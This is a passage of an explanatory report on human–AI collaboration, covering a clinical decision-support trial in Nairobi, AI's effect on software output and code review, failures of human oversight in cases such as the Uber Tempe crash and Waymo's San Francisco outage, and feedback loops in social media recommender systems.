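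The average shortfall also doesn't mean that people should leave the work to the AI, since the comparison with AI alone assumes that the AI can work alone. In the medical scenarios, the models scored 94.9% because the researchers gave them a complete written case. A patient at home has no such document, so somebody has to notice a symptom like the stiff neck and tell the model about it.

### The same kind of model in Nairobi

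Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, got much better results with GPT-4o. Its staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat patients of every age with all kinds of complaints. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed a tool called AI Consult to catch the staff's mistakes.

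In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask a language model for feedback. Penda reviewed 100 cases, found no unsafe advice, and rated 85 of the responses as better than neutral, so the tool would have scored well on a test of its advice alone. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct and practical.

Penda then redesigned how the tool fitted into a visit. The new version runs in the background and checks the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears on the screen for serious problems, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can reject the advice.

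Many details of the tool's design came from watching people use it. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In an early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, which produced a string of irrelevant warnings. Once the tool was in use, heavy traffic slowed its responses, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

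Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

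In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some training, but treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which chance could explain. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the model ran without showing alerts. Penda's engineers were still improving the software early on, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. But the underlying model was the same, and the benefit grew as the clinic changed how people worked with it.

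The design also addresses both losses that Bean and colleagues observed. The model reads the clinician's notes directly, so nobody has to decide what to type into a chat window, and a red alert is hard to overlook. The comparison is suggestive but uncontrolled, because trained clinicians differ from members of the public in many other ways.

The benefit itself is uncertain. The doctors on the panel judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records. Some of the improvement, especially the 32% fall in errors of history-taking, may therefore reflect better notes more than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Clinicians with and without the tool worked side by side and could learn from each other, so the study may have underestimated the tool's effect. Experiments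 on live platforms have the same problem on a much larger scale.

The evidence on patients' health is less encouraging. When called eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Most people recover from common illnesses anyway, so fewer errors might not noticeably change how patients feel within eight days. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The trial is strong evidence that the tool changed what clinicians recorded and decided, but not that it made patients healthier.

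### When only one step gets faster

AI can also make a person much faster at one task without making the whole job much faster. Suppose that a step takes up a share *p* of the total time, and that a tool makes it *s* times faster. The other steps still take 1 − *p*, while the faster step now takes *p/s*, so the whole job speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/s*)

The time spent on the rest of a task limits how much speeding up one part can help. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For example, a ten-hour software project might include four hours of writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, those four hours shrink to 48 minutes and the project takes 6.8 hours, a speed-up of about 1.47 times. Even if coding took no time, the other six hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67 times.

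The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as they did before. If the AI writes code that is longer or harder to check, those steps may take more time. If they take seven hours instead of six, the speed-up in the example falls from 1.47 to 1.28.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed this effect through the stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%.

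The gains shrank at each later stage. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, but the number of proposed changes to a project by 65% and finished releases by 20%. Releases rose by 30% with the tools combined, but that figure excludes independent agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because they cannot release software directly. The 180% rise in commits does include them, so comparing it with the 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap. Without independent agents, commits rose by 140%, which is still far more than releases.

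The researchers explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is low. If both inputs carry equal weight, for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

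output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

With both inputs starting at 1, doubling the code raises output by about 21%. No amount of extra code can raise output by more than 26% unless people do more of the remaining work or do it faster.

More app releases don't necessarily lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

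### Twice as many changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these later stages using a mid-sized software firm's internal records. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the shared code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

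The company succeeded on the raw count, with average monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests with AI. The effect grew slowly as developers gained experience with the tools, and it was small and not statistically significant in older code.

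The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The firm also paid for unlimited use, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. They found no sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

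Reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, around 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and around 99 of the 310 had no human review.

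Amdahl's law predicts a queue at the review stage, and pull requests labelled as AI-written did take about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. But the company also avoided part of the bottleneck by letting software do work that people used to do, which makes the gain harder to judge. The company has removed a real constraint if automated review catches the same problems that people did, but otherwise some of the extra speed came from checking less.

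The available measures of quality do not show a sudden decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of quick bug fixes. But those measures can miss security flaws, failures in use and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years. The company's target, merged pull requests per engineer, would not reflect any of these problems or the number of changes nobody had read.

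## Does a human overseer make an automated system safer?

Companies and lawmakers often respond to worries about automation by assigning a person to watch, correct or stop the machine. This makes the system safer only if the person notices the machine's errors, can fix them in time and doesn't add too many new ones. By April 2026, about a third of the code changes at a software firm studied by He et al. had no human review. How much this matters depends on how many faults a human reviewer would have caught.

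### Why overseers miss errors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, points out that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators are usually left to watch the controls and take over when something unusual happens, and automation makes people worse at both.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

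Taking over also requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may take over as a novice, just when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an overseer responding to an alarm may have only seconds. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

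She also thought that checking a computer's decisions could be an "impossible task". If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the overseer can't check a decision by redoing it. They can only ask whether it looks acceptable, relying on the human judgement that the computer was supposed to improve on. Her argument is too pessimistic for some tasks, since a driver can see that a suggested route leads into a closed road without planning a better one. It is more convincing for a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime over the next two years, because nobody can check the prediction when it is made.

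Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, further weakens human oversight. People may overlook a problem because no alarm sounded, or follow bad advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify what the machine did.

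Good performance can strengthen the bias. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that each satisfactory result makes people readier to rely on the next, while serious failures are too rare for them to learn caution. They also warn that oversight can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A benefits officer, for example, might have one minute to read a long file, see only the algorithm's score, or need a manager's permission to overrule it. The paper is a synthesis and doesn't estimate how common such arrangements are. One of its remedies is to make reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. That takes more thought than copying a reading, but a hurried reviewer could still reuse the same sentence every time.

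### Ten million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes ten million decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 100,000 errors. If human reviewers check every decision and miss 5% of the errors, 5,000 get through. If they tend to agree with the machine and miss 60%, 60,000 get through, although the company can still say that a person reviewed every case. At 30 seconds each, reviewing every decision would take about 83,000 hours a day, which would require more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

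The company could save most of that work by reviewing only the decisions that its software flags as doubtful. If the software flags 2% of decisions, including half of the errors, about 210 people can do the job. But even if they miss only 5% of the errors they see, 52,500 errors remain, nearly all in cases nobody reviewed. Improving the software's choice of cases could therefore prevent more errors than making the reviewers more careful.

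Reviewers can also wrongly reverse some of the 9.9 million correct decisions. If they check every decision and catch 95% of the errors, they remove 95,000. If they also reverse 1% of the correct decisions, they add 99,000, leaving 104,000 errors at the end of the day instead of 100,000. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are, but it shows why an accurate machine needs an overseer who rarely reverses correct decisions.

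### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

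The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the category changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path correctly. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took control. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the severity of the impact. Otherwise, the design relied on the operator to act, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before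 it.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash, so the human safeguard could have worked. But Uber had given the operator little support. Five months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one, because a new tablet made it easier to record events during the drive. The remaining operator had to watch the road and occasionally look at the tablet. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Earlier on the same trip, along the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

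The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Choosing to watch television is different from trying to pay attention and failing, but a company that asks people to monitor a mostly reliable machine for hours should prepare for both.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might interfere with Uber's equipment. In a reconstruction by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided a pedestrian dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's system on and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road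 for several seconds.

### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Early public discussion was less balanced. Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the operator.

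*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of how much was left, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission said the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but she objects to leaving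 out the designers who chose the instruments and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The Therac-25 accidents were an exception to this pattern. The radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the machine's display had misled the technicians about the dose, and that investigators had spent months finding the cause before the story became public.

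The Tempe crash fits her concept only partly, because the operator could have prevented it by watching the road. But blaming only the operator would have left in place the braking delay and the practice of using a single operator. A company that can hold an operator responsible for every missed hazard also has less reason to pay for a second operator.

### Oversight on paper

Laws can call for a human overseer without requiring anyone to check whether one will help. Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, so an agency can comply by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends. Others require that officials be free to depart from the recommendation, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without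 defining it precisely.

Green argues that human oversight often fails to help even when the overseer has real discretion. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

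His deeper objection is that a rule requiring oversight can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable. He thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that their form of oversight works, and use it only after the public has reviewed and approved the justification.

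The evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a tool for screening reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, so adding an algorithm may help even when people use it badly. A judge may also detain someone for a legitimate reason that the score leaves out, although this wouldn't explain harsher treatment of Black defendants with equal scores. Green's alternative is still a proposal, and public reviewers could also approve a bad algorithm if they lack the time or expertise to question it.

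Green was writing when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and Article 14 of the final Act addresses some of the weaknesses he describes. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, and requires companies to design them so people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

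These requirements go beyond a signature at the end of a process. But knowing about automation bias does not eliminate it, and Article 14 sets no limit on the share of errors that overseers may miss. A company could provide a clear display, a stop button and trained staff, and still not know whether the staff catch 95% of errors or 40%.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The new dates, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

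### When AI checks people

The roles can also be reversed, with a person doing the work and AI checking for mistakes. Penda Health's tool did this for clinicians in Nairobi, and the Volvo braking system that Uber switched off did it for drivers. The AI can help even if it isn't better than the person, as long as it detects some of what the person misses.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that this would be decisive only if the model worked alone. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, a model spots 70%, and their errors are independent, adding the model cuts missed hazards from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3). For a tired researcher who spots only half of the hazards, it cuts them from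 50% to 15%.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the researcher and the model make errors independently. Hazards that are hard for people to recognise may also be hard for a model that learned from people's writing. If the model misses 60% of the hazards that the researcher overlooks, the pair misses 12% instead of 6%. The researcher may also be less attentive because the model is there. If that lowers their own detection rate from 80% to 60%, the pair again misses 12%, even with independent errors. The model's warnings also help only if the researcher acts on them.

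Radpour treats false alarms mainly as an inconvenience compared with missed hazards. This underestimates the harm if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, or if checking them takes attention away from the work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

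Radpour proposes that benchmarks measure how much safer people become with a model's help, including how far its errors overlap with theirs and how often they act on its advice. An experimenter could plant the same hazards in two sets of laboratory plans and randomly assign researchers to check them with or without the model. If researchers missed 20% of the hazards alone and 12% with the model, its help would have reduced the miss rate by eight percentage points, whatever its score when tested alone. The same experiment could count false alarms and measure the time spent on them.

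### The San Francisco power cut

Human help can also run out when many machines need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped before intersections and others in the middle, and cars had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

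Waymo explained the stoppages three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes requests human confirmation before the car proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received, how many people were available to answer them or how many cars got stuck.

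Such a backlog can grow quickly. A hypothetical team of 20 people who each answer two requests a minute can handle 40 a minute, twice the number that normally arrive. If a power cut raises the number to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 15 minutes. A test of one car at one traffic light without power would not reveal this delay, because somebody would answer at once.

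Some of the stranded cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some cars might have to move before others could, which is hard to arrange if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and depend less on human confirmation.

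### When is it safer to remove the person?

Bainbridge's answer depends on how fast things can go wrong and whether the system can safely stop. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its crew needs the skills and information to keep control.

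The Tempe crash is evidence for automating the last second of an emergency. By the time Uber's software recognised the danger, it was too late for a person to take over, but automatic braking could still have reduced the force of the impact. Elish says that Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult situations. Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis found no synergy on average, which is also a reason to test the machine without its overseer.

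Waymo says its cars have driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously and have improved road safety. If independent evidence confirms the safety improvement, that would be a strong reason not to put a driver back in each car. But good results on ordinary days are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in rare events that affect the whole fleet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

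The power cut also weakens the assumption that a car can always make itself safe by stopping, because many cars stopped at once can block a fire engine. Police officers still had to direct traffic by hand at intersections where the lights had failed, which required them to notice what was unusual and improvise. The Allegheny screeners likewise corrected errors that the algorithm would have left in place.

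The case for removing a human overseer is therefore strongest when the machine must act faster than a person can, or when trials show that human corrections do more harm than good. It is weaker when the overseer has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Even then, a company has to plan for all its machines needing help at once. Waymo's update should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but if the outage information is wrong, many cars could make the same mistake with fewer people checking them.

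## How do recommender systems and their users change each other?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed. On a large platform, nobody checks each choice before the user sees it. Users become humans in the loop, usually without meaning to, because every like, comment or skipped post provides a kind of correction by becoming data for later choices.

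### How a post gets its place

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, explains how these systems work. The big platforms differ in detail but follow similar steps, and descriptions that two of them published in 2026 still fit his outline.

The system first gathers candidate posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026) explains that Facebook collects posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, and that a lightweight model then picks about 500 of them. A separate system handles suggestions from elsewhere. X (2026) says in the notes to its published code that it draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on other posts that a model matches to the user's past behaviour.

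Next, a model predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X lists 15 possible actions, including liking a post, replying to it, pausing on it, reporting it and blocking its author. Facebook's predictions include how likely someone is to scroll past a post and how long they would stay on a website it links to. These predictions depend mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. People are still hard to predict, and Narayanan reported in 2023 that users engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms.

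The system then combines the predictions into a score, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(action 1) + *w*₂ × P(action 2) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is the weight the platform gives it. On X, actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments for variety. For example, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and Facebook tries not to show several videos in a row. The platform records what the user does with the resulting feed and uses those records to train the next version of the model.

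### Why accuracy can't settle the weights

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a photo of a friend's puppy, and a 0.5% chance of commenting on it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking post B, a complaint about parking fees, and a 2% chance of commenting on it. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and B scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24, so B comes first. If a comment counts only 2, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A comes first. B comes first whenever a comment counts more than four likes.

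The predictions are equally accurate both times. A test of the model could check whether 2% of such users comment on B, but not whether a comment is worth two likes or ten. It also couldn't show whether the comments were congratulations or insults, unless someone had decided to predict that too.

The people who run the platform have to choose the weights. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature from its system and relies on a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots, to learn what is relevant. But the system still uses weights, and Machine Learning At Scale, an engineering newsletter, found 22 weighted actions in the code. X's notes don't include the values. The company did publish them in 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter, and kept them in a file separate from the code because they change so often.

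In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of that release. He was glad that the formula didn't seem to count how long people paused over a post, because people often stare at things they would never share. X's 2026 list includes pausing, but outsiders can't tell how much it matters without knowing its weight.

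### Users, creators and companies adapt

A feed's records are a poor measure of what people like because they cover only the posts that the system showed, and people pay more attention to posts at the top. If someone watches an angry video to the end and later regrets it, the platform records the viewing but not the regret. The model then predicts more interest in similar videos, and the feed shows the user more of them. Small differences can grow as this repeats. Narayanan suggests that a post 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times the reach.

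Sometimes the records contain hardly any sign of trouble. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) applies Leveson's idea of safety as a control problem to cases such as the violent and sexual videos that reached children on YouTube Kids. YouTube had relied on viewers to flag bad videos, but young children may not realise that a video is disturbing or know how to respond. The controller at Überlingen had a similar problem when he didn't know what instructions the crews had received from TCAS. YouTube later switched to creators it had approved in advance.

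Creators learn what the ranking rewards. Until 2012, YouTube favoured videos that people were likely to click on, and sexualised thumbnails became common. It then switched to ranking videos by expected watch time. On TikTok, videos under 15 seconds still dominated after the company removed its limit on length. Narayanan thinks this may be because people are more likely to finish them, and the ranking counts finished videos as a strong signal.

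Companies also adapt to their own measurements. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys to train a model that recognised posts people considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. A team with a target for app visits will tend to keep changes that raise visits and reject those that lower them. After enough changes, the feed will suit the target, even if nobody wanted to make it worse.

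Since all three loops run at once, it's hard to say who is responsible for the result. Narayanan argues that effects like Twitter's negativity come from the interaction between users and the algorithm, though some people blame one or the other. He also thinks researchers are far from being able to observe the loops in full, partly because platforms give them too little access.

### Predictions that change the outcome

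In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe the loop between a model and its data mathematically. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, people sometimes predict an illness in order to prevent it, and if they succeed, the prediction looks wrong.

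Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, *D*. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's settings. *D*(*θ*) describes the data that appear once people act on that particular model. The error that matters is then the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = average error of model *θ* on data from *D*(*θ*)

A test on old records measures something else, because those records came from the world as it was under an earlier model.

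A model can now be the best in two ways. A *stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes it as a model that no one could prove suboptimal from its own data. An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models, where performative risk is a model's error on the data it would produce.

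Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a football clip in a feed. Suppose half the users are fans, who have a 70% chance of watching the clip without the model's influence, and the other half have a 30% chance. A higher prediction moves the clip up the feed, so each 10 percentage points the model predicts above 50% raises a fan's chance by 2 points. Predictions below 50% lower the other users' chances at the same rate.

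The first model predicts 70% for fans, and 74% of them watch. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% watch. The prediction soon settles at 75%, which is exactly the share of fans who then watch, so this is the stable model. The optimal model predicts about 83% for fans, but only about 77% of them watch. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because its predictions push fans towards always watching and everyone else towards never watching, which makes individuals easier to predict.

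The "optimal" model is therefore the one with the lowest prediction error, and it may be bad for users. Similarly, if a model is stable and users do just what it predicted, the company knows that the loop has settled, but not whether users would have chosen the resulting feed.

Retraining can still work well. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a stable model if the error function has a suitable shape and the data doesn't change too much when the model changes slightly. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. But if the conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also describes an example in which retraining settles on a model with the highest possible performative risk.

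The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is doubtful for a social network, where creators may take months to work out what a new ranking rewards. Data from the first week could look fine even if the ranking causes problems later.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced a major change to its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher. He said people would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more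 valuable.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that Facebook also made the change because it feared users might eventually leave, after comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. It measured the change's success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected.

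Narayanan pieced the formula together from public descriptions and leaked documents, and he believes that such weights were also used in the ranking itself. With a like weighted at 1 and a comment at 30, the parking complaint would outrank the puppy, 0.64 to 0.25.

The change achieved some of its aims. Time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed. Tests in August 2018 showed that the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

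Publishers and political parties had begun to adapt to Facebook's new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post that mocked white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Facebook's researchers also reported that Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

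Much of this evidence comes from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed, whose traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, had reason to complain, and political parties might prefer to blame Facebook for their own attacks. The Journal also cites a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period measured begins with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. The more persuasive evidence is that a publisher and parties in several countries described the same pressure, and that Facebook's own data scientists took it seriously.

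Liu and Dean suggest why Facebook might not have foreseen the problem. When engineers developed the new metric, long comments may not have been strongly linked to hostile posts. The link may have become stronger only after the ranking began to reward comments and people responded. If so, better predictions on the old data would not have helped, because the hostile posts had not yet been written.

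Facebook's staff proposed several fixes, one of which removed a bonus for posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for civic and health information in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the fix more widely but would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). Narayanan reports that Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. He suspects that this gave divisive posts a further advantage, although the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

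Facebook disputed the Journal's conclusions. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. His point is reasonable, but the claim in the internal memos was only that the change had made Facebook an angrier place. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this.

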